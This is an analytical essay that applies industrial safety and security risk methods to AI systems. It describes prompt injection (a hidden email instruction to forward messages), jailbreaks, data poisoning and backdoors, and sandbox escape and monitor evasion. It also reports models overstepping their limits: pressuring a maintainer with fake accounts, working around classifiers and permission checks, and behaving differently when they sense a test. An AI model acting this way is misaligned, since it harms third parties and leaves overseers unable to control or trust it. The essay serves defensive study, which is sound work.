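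*Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024), a study for a Finnish project on connected mobile machines, concludes that the two fields need to cooperate especially when identifying risks and deciding how to treat them. This fits the strengths of the joint methods, which help people find combined causes and choose measures that don't interfere with each other. The methods help much less with estimating how likely an attack is.

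### Size, staff, secrecy and new threats

The use of invented probabilities is a serious objection to Cyber LOPA, but not to every joint method. The reactor's tree is useful without numbers, and STPA-Sec doesn't require them.

All the joint methods have to deal with a large number of combinations. If the pressure can rise in ten accidental ways and the trip can fail in ten, the safety team has 100 combinations to consider. If there are also ten malicious ways for each, the joint team has 400. Tantawy and colleagues simplified their attack trees because complete ones could take up several pages, and they analysed only one of the reactor's two hazards. Companies can limit the work by starting with the worst consequences and setting aside any scenario that a sufficiently large relief valve would stop. They then have to be sure that the valve would work, because they won't look at those scenarios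 again.

Many companies also lack the people for joint analysis. The Japanese suppliers that Tahara and colleagues interviewed had almost nobody who understood both safety and security well. A joint team can manage with one specialist from each field if they can explain their work to each other, but they will spend many hours on questions that concern only one of them. Coordinated work takes less of their time but doesn't remove the shortage. Johnson and colleagues expect that somebody will need to manage the links between the safety and security arguments, much as a systems integrator does, and that person has to understand both fields.

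Secrecy is a stronger reason to keep some of the work separate. A complete attack-fault tree for the reactor would show an intruder which steps lead to a rupture, and everyone on the joint team would need access to it. The company could give most of the safety team a version that includes the effects of each attack but not the steps. That would be close to the arrangement Johnson and colleagues propose.

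New threats cause the most lasting difficulty. An ordinary safety analysis can stay valid for years if the plant doesn't change, but in a joint calculation a newly discovered flaw can suddenly change the result. In the Cyber LOPA example, if *a* rose from 0.003 to 0.004, the SIL 2 function would no longer be adequate, and the company might have to repeat its safety approval. If AI tools find flaws more quickly, this will happen more often.

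Keeping the analyses separate wouldn't make the reactor safer, since the flaw exists whether or not it appears in the safety calculation. The only benefit would be less paperwork for the company, and the safety team might never be told about the flaw. For this reason, Johnson and colleagues expect their belief network to be most useful during operation. When a security requirement fails, its links in the network show which safety requirements to check, and the rest of the safety analysis can stay as it is.

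## Which parts of AI safety work already assume that security holds?

Companies that develop large AI models also separate safety work from security work. *AI safety* work is meant to prevent harm from a model's own behaviour or from how people use it. *AI security* work protects the model, its data and the computers it runs on against adversaries.

In industrial plants, safety deals mainly with accidents and security with adversaries. In AI, work roughly counts as safety if it protects people from the model, and as security if it protects the model from people. Stopping someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon therefore usually counts as AI safety work, even though that person is an adversary.

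Usage of "safety" and "security" varies in AI, though. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which still tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, divides its plans into security, alignment, safeguards and policy. *Alignment* concerns the model's own goals and behaviour, and *safeguards* are measures against misuse, such as filters.

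### The industrial terms applied to AI

Many companies keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it over the internet. A *classifier*, a separate and usually smaller AI program, may read each question and answer and block anything that would help build a biological weapon. This classifier is the closest equivalent to the reactor's high-pressure trip.

| Industrial term | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
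|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | The model | Some of the protection, such as a trained tendency to refuse, is inside the model |
| Safety function | A classifier that blocks dangerous answers | It has to judge what a text means, while the trip compares a pressure with a fixed number |
| Safe state | A blocked answer or a closed account | The user keeps whatever the model has already written |
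| Hazard and risk analysis | Tests of what the model can do, with scenarios for how people could misuse it | The hazard can grow with every new model |
| Threat-risk assessment | An analysis of who might steal or alter the model, and how | Theft alone can cause the harm, without any tampering |
| Security environment | The protections around the model's files, the classifiers, the user accounts and the test computers | Some of these belong to outside partners |
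| Safety integrity level (SIL) | None | |

The companies' frameworks have *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. A threshold grades the hazard, as one might grade a reactor by the pressure it can reach, but not how dependably the protection works. The standard for dependability in Anthropic's policy is a "strong argument", with no set failure rate.

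In 2025, Anthropic gave a rough estimate that a highly effective *universal jailbreak*, a way to get past the safeguards on almost any question, would be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer. A trip that was off on 10–20% of days would have a PFD of 0.1 to 0.2, which is too high even for SIL 1. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it knew of no day in at least the previous six months when such a jailbreak was publicly available.

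The comparison with a SIL is harsh, because the company thinks a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so one open day would help little. But the company admits that it isn't sure of this, and a patient user can wait for the right moment, like the intruder at the reactor.

Such a figure also covers only the conversations that pass through the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that the classifiers had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report, published during those months, described regular tests that sent identical prompts through three platforms to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. These tests apparently left out the contractors' route. As with the key switch at Petro Rabigh,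 the protection existed, but nobody had noticed that it wasn't working everywhere.

### What theft does to a safety claim

A model's *weights* are the numbers that its training produces. They are stored in files, and anybody with the files and enough computing power can run the model. Most safeguards are not in those files:

| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens after somebody steals the weights |
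|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the weights | The thief can remove most of them with a little further training |
| Classifiers | On the company's servers | The thief runs the model without them |
| Monitoring of conversations | On the company's servers | The company sees nothing |
| Account bans | In the company's customer records | The thief doesn't need an account |
| Repairs for newly found jailbreaks | On the company's servers | The repairs never reach the stolen copy |

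Any claim based on these safeguards is therefore conditional, in the same way as the reactor's PFD. Suppose the safeguards fail to stop one determined group in 100, and there is a 2% chance that a given group has a stolen copy. Then the chance that the group gets the help it wants is:

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.03

If the safeguards were ten times as good, the result would still be about 0.021. These figures are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the combined attack on the reactor.

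Theft is harder to undo than a disabled trip. The reactor's engineers can reload the approved program, but an AI company can't recall a stolen copy. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, the chance that a stolen copy exists is nearly 10% after five years. But if downloadable models keep catching up within about half a year, a theft adds most to the danger in the first months afterward.

Some safety claims would hold even if the model were stolen. Anthropic protects its weaker models less heavily because it believes they would contribute little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to an attacker. Like the reactor's relief valve, this argument doesn't depend on security, but it stops holding as models improve. In the February report, Anthropic was no longer sure that its stronger models were below the threshold for known biological weapons, so its claim about them depended on safeguards,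 which in turn depended on security.

Claims that a model itself behaves well depend partly on security. They assume that nobody has tampered with the model or its training, but they don't require the weights to stay secret.

### Security in the companies' frameworks

Under its 2023 draft framework, OpenAI would decide whether to release a model based on the risk that remained after safeguards, but would set the level of security based on the risk before safeguards were applied. This is right, because a thief gets the model without the safeguards. The reactor company would do the same if it chose its locks and firewalls as though the plant had no trip.

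OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version of April 2025, has two thresholds. The company doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to a commentary on this version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reaching High in biology, chemistry or hacking triggers security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if outsiders will use the model. Reaching High in AI that speeds up AI research triggers only security controls. Security is then the only protection the framework requires at High, rather than just a condition for other protections.

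OpenAI still separates safety from security. The contents list of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) puts safety mitigations in the chapter on risk assessment and security in its own chapter. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

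Companies now use a scale for weight security from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2024. The report lists 38 ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the opponent each should withstand. SL1 should withstand amateurs, and SL5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND thought no company could yet resist. The levels follow the same idea as the SLs in IEC 62443, but the numbers are not interchangeable.

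Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its framework in February of that year, to show which capabilities need the strongest protection against theft. The latest edition is version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter "Security Level 2+" but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

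Anthropic has moved furthest from separate requirements. In May 2025, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set separate standards for deployment and security. The version in force since July 2026 instead recommends a single argument that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Anyone making that argument has to consider deployment safeguards and security against theft together.

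At the two higher thresholds that mention theft, for novel biological or chemical weapons and for automated research, the policy says this would probably take security at roughly RAND's SL4. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them by itself. Its own plan is more modest and includes experimental "moonshot" security projects, which Anthropic (2026) lists as launched by April.

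### A condition with a gap in it

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic made a conditional safety claim and stated the condition. It believed that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its stronger models, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that judgment. Its claim about known biological weapons was similarly limited to individuals and relatively small teams, who would rarely be able to defeat that security. This is close to the record that Ladkin wanted from safety engineers.

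The two limits leave a gap, because a state could steal the weights and leak them, deliberately or through carelessness, and a small team could then use the leaked copy. The report calls this unlikely, partly because the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down.

That answer is reasonable if the thief offers the model on a website. It is weaker if people pass the files to one another, because then no single copy would be worth shutting down. The claim about small teams therefore depends partly on security against states, which the report doesn't claim. The reactor company would make a similar mistake if it protected the trip against ordinary criminals but forgot that they can buy tools from more skilled attackers.

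### Secrecy and outside review

Under IEC TR 63069, security measures should not impair safety functions. At an AI company, secrecy more often interferes with checking a safety function than with the function itself. The February report lists eight variants of the biological threat, one of them blacked out, and omits a whole section on safeguards "for public safety considerations". An attacker might well have used the details, but an outside reader can't tell whether the missing section strengthens the argument or contains its main weakness. Peter Bishop's safety assessors had the same difficulty with secret security recommendations.

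Anthropic's current policy requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists. If it commissions an external review, the reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any are relevant to a disagreement. They may not reveal confidential facts such as the model's architecture or size, but are otherwise free to criticise. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

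The procedure would have helped Bishop's assessors a lot, but it is required only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version couldn't judge the conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may ask for a review. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Trust had not asked for one for the August report. At least 200 employees see the full text of each report, which gives some protection against misleading redactions, though they all work for the company whose claims they are checking.

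Secrecy about incidents can also delay safety work at other companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sealed test environment. This led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked for some time. It also based simulated tests partly on the details that OpenAI had published. A company can usually describe such an incident without explaining how to exploit the flaw, and can add the technical details once the flaw is fixed.

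### Tests that depended on a sealed computer

People who test a model's hacking skills need a version without the usual safeguards, because a classifier that blocks hacking also hides how well the model can hack. During the test, the computer's isolation has to replace the missing safeguards. This is a very pure form of layered separation, in which one team isolates the test environment, or *sandbox*, and another team runs a dangerous experiment inside it on the assumption that the isolation holds.

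In the three incidents, it did not hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside partner had left internet access open by mistake. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, so the false assumption was written into the test itself. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. (The models' own behaviour also contributed.)

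According to thezvi, the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs. Three incidents in that many runs is a rate of about 2×10⁻⁵, which would fall in the SIL 4 range in the table of PFDs. But a test that runs so often can do harm even at a very low rate per run, and nobody had chosen that rate or knew about it.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules:

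- Partners check the isolation before every evaluation and keep the keys for reaching the model outside the sandbox.
- Under close supervision, they first let the model try to break out, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.
- A monitor follows the model's actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.
- The instructions say "You should not access the internet" and no longer "You do not have internet access".

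The last rule is a small change, but it replaces a claim about security with an instruction that makes sense even if the claim is false. The monitor does something similar for the testers, who would now find out during the run if the seal failed.

The pause shows the conflict in reverse, with a security measure delaying a safety check. It protected other people's computers, but while it lasted, outsiders couldn't test the hacking skills of unreleased models. A short pause to repair a known fault seems reasonable. But a company that made outside testing permanently difficult for security reasons would be like a plant operator who locks a relief valve shut to keep intruders from tampering with it.

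In the spring, Anthropic had been reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights. By November, it was giving outside testers more access, and METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This should improve their findings, but every embedded tester is also a new insider, and sophisticated insiders are among the attackers that the February report excluded.

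These two policies can be compatible. A tester can question a model that has no safeguards for months without copying its weights, just as an assessor can time the reactor's trip without a password for the engineering workstation. Access to an unfiltered model is still risky because somebody could steal the tester's login, but the company can cancel a login, which it can't do with stolen weights.

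### AI in industrial safety functions

When a plant uses AI, both meanings of safety apply to the same equipment. ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject in January 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, titled *Functional safety and AI systems*. It classifies AI by its role in relation to the safety function. The reactor company might use AI in four places:

| Use of AI | Relation to the high-pressure trip |
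|---|---|
| A model decides when to shut the feed and open the vent | The model is part of the safety function |
| Engineers use a model to help write the safety controller's program | The model isn't in the plant, but its mistakes may be |
| A model adjusts the feed and the cooling | The model is outside the safety function but can change how often the trip has to act |
| A model on a separate network plans deliveries | The model has no effect on the trip as long as the networks stay separate |

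The delivery planner's classification depends on security. In ISO/IEC TR 5469, the lowest category is for AI that can't affect the safety function because the designers have sufficiently segregated it and controlled its behaviour. If somebody later connects the two networks, or an intruder finds a way across, the planner no longer belongs in that category, even though nobody has changed the model.

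The model that adjusts the feed shows why the third category matters. Suppose it runs the reactor closer to its limits, and the pressure reaches the alarm point once every two years instead of once every ten. The trip still has a PFD of 5×10⁻³, but the company can now expect 2.5×10⁻³ ruptures a year, or one in 400 years. The safety team therefore has to know about the model, even though it does not interact with the safety controller.

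Putting a model inside the trip is much harder to justify. The technical report sorts AI technology into the same three classes as the draft third edition of IEC 61508. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods to fill the gap. For class III, nobody can yet name a sufficient set of methods. The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

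Testing alone doesn't solve the problem, because the results hold only if the simulated demands resemble the real ones. If a model handles 300 simulated demands without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its PFD is about 3/300, or 10⁻², which is the edge of SIL 2. But an attacker who can choose the sensor readings will look for a demand that was not among the 300.

A safer design in the technical report uses a conventional supervision function to keep the AI's behaviour within fixed limits. At the reactor, the model could adjust the feed while the existing trip stayed unchanged. The company would then claim SIL 2 for the trip and nothing for the model except its effect on the trip's demand rate.

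Official security advice is similar. In December 2025 the US agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. It also says that people should stay responsible for the process and have a way to run it safely if the AI fails. Where possible, it recommends, the plant should send data out to the AI system so that the system doesn't need a permanent connection into the control network.

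The reactor company could follow this by copying its temperature and pressure readings to a model outside the plant, which would send suggestions to the operators. Someone who took over the model could give bad advice but couldn't move a valve. The operators would still have to recognise bad advice, which becomes harder once they have seen a few hundred good suggestions. They also couldn't act on a suggestion in the two seconds between the alarm point and a rupture, so the trip has to remain independent of both the model and the operators.

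## Where does the separation break down for AI systems?

A plant can copy its readings to an AI model and keep the model away from the valves, because the safety trip doesn't need to read text from strangers. But many AI systems do need to read such text. A chatbot answers anyone who writes to it, and an AI *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may read web pages, documents and email from anywhere. Layered separation relies on countermeasures that keep hostile input away from the equipment, but a company can't simply stop a hostile email at the perimeter if the model's job is to read email.

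### Hostile text in an ordinary message

In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user hides an instruction in material the model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. If the attack succeeds when the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker needs no password and can send the same email to a thousand people.

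The reactor company's usual countermeasures do little against this. Its firewall lets email through because the company wants to receive it. Authentication shows who sent a message but not whether the message contains an instruction, and the attacker may be using a real supplier's account. A false pressure reading can mislead the safety controller, but it can't reprogram it. A language model, by contrast, receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and only its training keeps them apart.

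Injection is a practical problem. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection extract data without any action by the user.

Models have become much better at resisting known injections. The testing company Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios in which success would cause irreversible harm, such as a data leak or an unintended payment. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

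| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best result for another developer's model was 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect attempts, which are contained in outside material.

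As a PFD, 0.1% would fall on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate would fall in SIL 1. But these figures come from fixed collections of attacks, while a PFD describes demands that arise by accident. Participants in Gray Swan's competition often tailored their attacks to particular models, and those models usually do worse on the benchmark, so Anthropic reports only models that were not targets. A real attacker would tailor attacks to the model the victim uses. On the other hand, the test left out the extra protection against injection in Anthropic's products.

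*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) shows how far apart two such figures can be. An outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's coding agent, and none succeeded. 720 runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, by the rule used earlier for the trip. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the 0.4% limit holds only for attacks that resemble the 72 scenarios.

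Persistence also helps attackers. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo tried to jailbreak GPT-5.2, an older model, its success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations with several turns. PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in the result, reports in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark that some injections succeed against every provider's leading models.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that accident rates are a poor guide once an attacker controls what triggers the failure, as Ladkin argued about industrial software. Security specialists therefore prefer to judge a defence by its worst case.

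An agent that reads outside email doesn't have a security environment in the strict sense of IEC TR 63069, because its filters are in place but nobody can show that they are effective against the next attack. The same objection applied to the reactor, but the reactor company could lock a cable in a duct or disconnect a workstation, whereas an email agent can't do its job without access to email.

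The division of labour between safety and security also becomes less clear. A filter has to judge what a text means to find a hidden instruction, so it is usually an AI model itself, with its own error rate. Anthropic uses one layer to inspect what the agent reads and another to block dangerous actions. Like the reactor's alarm and trip, these layers are not independent if one attacker can defeat both. Here, a single text could do so. The action filter is still useful because sending a month of messages to a stranger looks suspicious whatever the email said.

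### Training data that passes inspection

An attacker can also act months before anybody uses the model. *Data poisoning* means adding training examples that teach a model unwanted behaviour. The result may be a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Anthropic trains its models on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, so outsiders write much of the material.

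The reactor's monthly check compares the running program with the approved copy. A poisoned model would pass, because the approved copy would be poisoned too. The developer has to catch the poisoning earlier, for example by screening the data.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) tested such screening in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told Anthropic's Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let Claude practise against the screen. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. An outsider who couldn't practise against the screen would have a harder task.

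Screening can also fail when two datasets together have an effect that neither has alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model never answered in German after being trained on them. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists for other users to the training data. The resulting model answered in German for 72% of test questions that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't.

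They propose that because the name and the task always occur together in the original lists, the model can't learn which one goes with the German and tends to link it to the task. The harmless lists contain the task without the name, so the model now links the German to the name. In a similar experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tests under an instruction to cheat. Adding harmless examples raised the share of misaligned answers under that instruction from about 7%, the untrained model's normal rate, to 16%. The share under an ordinary instruction didn't change.

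Someone who tested each dataset separately would have approved both. The reactor's engineers made a similar mistake with two updates that each fitted within the trip's time margin. The developer therefore has to examine the whole training set and the finished model, although testers who don't know the trigger may still see nothing wrong. However, the experiments used small models, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples and didn't occur with unrelated harmless data.

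A simple purity rule for training data would be hard to justify, because researchers disagree about what makes poison work. Some earlier experiments found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, not their share of the data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that for its own attack the share mattered, not the number. The tested defences barely affected that attack, but it failed for some combinations of trigger and behaviour. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible.

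Poisoned data can also affect the safety function. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog studied how a malicious insider or a misaligned AI might put a backdoor into a safety classifier, and whether human testers would notice that the classifier had become weaker. Anyone measuring the classifier's reliability therefore needs to know where its training data came from and who could change that data. A strict layered separation would leave those questions to the security team.

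### A model with authorised access

An AI agent with a login and permissions can misuse its authorised access, as in the inside attacks that IEC TR 63069 describes, although the report's definition of these attacks is meant for people.

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no actual harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the model did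 not have to break out of anything.

Safety and security specialists would have trouble dividing this case between them, because the line in IEC TR 63069 between foreseeable misuse and malevolent action is hard to apply to a model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often treated its targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. It is unclear whether to call this a mistake or malice, and the maintainer would have needed the same protection either way.

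Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 within the company, outside of tests, and found that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents without permission checks. The model did this to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term deception. In another case, which Anthropic cites as a warning, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Incidents on the scale of AISI's seem rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records found four cases of models entering real systems, one more than the company had first announced, and no others as serious.

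Such counts are reassuring only if tests and monitors would reveal the behaviour. The valve that the reactor company tests behaves as it would in an emergency, but a model can sometimes tell a test from real use. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of the records from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

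Monitoring during use could make up for weak tests, and the monitor is often another AI model that reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

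The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports results from AISI's tests. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

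These results make it risky for each team to rely on the other. The alignment team might accept some doubt about a model because it expects the sandbox to contain it, while the security team accepts a simple sandbox because the model has passed its alignment tests. Both judgments look reasonable, but each depends on the other, so neither team can justify its decision independently. AISI's rule after the incident avoids this circular reasoning by requiring a test environment to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This reverses the assumption in IEC TR 63069, because security now has to work without relying on the safety of the model.

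Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 comes close to a joint analysis of this problem. Its chapter on misalignment argues that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's measures would probably prevent catastrophe from milder forms. The appendix on those measures covers sandboxes, code review and the security of the model's weights, which a company that separated safety and security more strictly might have left to its security team. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which may catch errors but isn't independent evidence that Claude is safe.

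### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights. This affects classifiers, monitoring and account bans in the same way as theft of the weights would, except that the developer chooses it and everyone has access from the first day.

Any safety claim that begins "provided that the countermeasures are effective" is then worthless, because the condition is false for every copy outside the developer's control. The claim has to be based on the weights alone. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for downloadable models of proteins, without removing much else, but further training by a user could undo it.

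The other option, publishing only models too weak to be dangerous, is becoming less convincing. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Layered separation can still work for a company that downloads such a model and runs it on its own servers. The company can add filters, restrict access and check that nobody has altered its copy. These measures protect the company's own users and equipment but don't affect other copies of the model. Publishing the weights also helps safety research, and it allowed Clarke and colleagues to train and retrain Qwen and Gemma models.

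### The case for joining the fields, and for keeping them distinct

Qi and colleagues want AI risk management to cover both safety and security explicitly, whatever people call them. They worry mainly that experts and lawmakers will misunderstand each other. If researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean to include attacks, officials who know the narrower meaning from aviation or nuclear power may write rules that leave attacks out. The US medical device regulator faced a similar gap. It already required risk management but had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014. Developers can also overlook security. In a 2023 technical report on a language model by Touvron and colleagues, "safety" occurs 299 times and "security" five times.

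*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) takes nearly the same position. It treats safety and security as distinct disciplines but calls for a single risk management framework, with tests and monitoring that cover accidents and attacks together and teams that include specialists in both.

The best arguments for keeping the fields distinct also come from Qi and colleagues. A filter that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidents. A team that considered only the worst case might discard it, while a team that counted only accidents might trust it too much. Qi and colleagues therefore want separate results for ordinary use and for attacks. Security research can also be useful before there is any danger. If a jailbroken chatbot gives bomb-making advice that wouldn't work, the jailbreak has still defeated a safeguard that later models will need.

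Another reason to keep safety and security apart is diplomatic. The United States often found it easier to share techniques for nuclear safety than for nuclear security, because sharing security techniques could expose its own weak points. Negotiators had to define the difference carefully, since Chinese and Russian each use one word for both. An American research funding programme on safe learning systems also separates the two by excluding work on adversaries. Qi and colleagues also cite Khlaaf (2023), who would treat alignment, the safety of the whole system, and security as three distinct concepts.

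Qi and colleagues and the 2025 paper are closer in position than their titles suggest. Both recommend keeping safety and security distinct while considering both kinds of risk in one process, and neither measures whether this finds more problems. The usual division between protecting people from the model and protecting the model from people also works poorly for a model that has authorised access. An agent that works around its own monitor harms the system it belongs to, which is both a safety failure and a security failure.

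### An agent that reads email and changes files

Suppose the reactor company has an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates a shared drive with new prices, delivery dates and equipment data. The agent can change all 1,000 files on the drive. One file lists the alarm points that technicians use to set the safety controller after maintenance. The figures in this example are invented.

Under layered separation, the security team considers stolen passwords, infected attachments and prompt injection. It restricts the agent's login, scans attachments and installs a filter that, together with the model's own resistance, stops 99% of injections. The safety team assumes that this protection works and measures the agent's accidental errors. The agent reads 12,500 emails a year and changes a wrong file once per 1,000 emails, or 12.5 times a year. If these errors are spread evenly across the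 files, one will affect the alarm list about once in 80 years, so the safety team decides that weekly backups are enough.

Both teams have done competent work, but the safety team's calculation leaves out attacks, and the security team, which did list injection, doesn't know that one of the files can disable the trip. Suppose 50 hostile emails arrive each year and one in 100 gets through. The agent then follows a hostile instruction once every two years on average, and the attacker chooses the file. In the worst case, every attacker chooses the alarm list, and it changes 40 times as often as it would by accident. The true figure is probably much lower, because an outsider may not know that the list exists.

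A joint analysis starts from the harm, a wrong alarm point in the safety controller, and works back to its causes:

| Cause | Layered separation | Joint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a data sheet | The safety team finds it and estimates how often it happens | Finds it |
| An email contains a hidden instruction | The security team finds it, but nobody follows up the attacks that get through | Finds it and connects it to the trip |
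| The model has a backdoor from poisoned data | Each team may leave it to the other | Finds the possibility but can't estimate it |
| The agent goes beyond its task and "corrects" the list | The safety team may find it if it happens during tests | Finds it |
| A technician copies the list without checking it | Neither team may look at this step | Finds it if a technician takes part |

The first four causes have the same effect only because the agent can write to the alarm list. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the general point that an agent with more access can do more harm when it acts incorrectly. The company can remove the agent's permission to change that file, whatever it thinks of the model. A model ten times as good at resisting injection would reduce the worst case to one change in 20 years, which is still four times the accidental rate. Removing the permission prevents both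 accidents and attacks by this route, provided the drive enforces the restriction and the agent can't restore its own permission.

The joint analysis takes more work at the start. If one safety engineer and one security specialist each spend three days on separate analyses, the company pays for six days of work. A joint team would also need someone from purchasing and a technician, and four people working for four days makes 16 days of work. The measures also take time. If a person had to approve a change after each of the 50 emails a day, at three minutes each, it would take two and a half hours a day, and the person would soon approve changes without checking them. If the joint team finds that only 20 of the files affect equipment, and there are two changes a day in total to those files, the approvals take six minutes a day.

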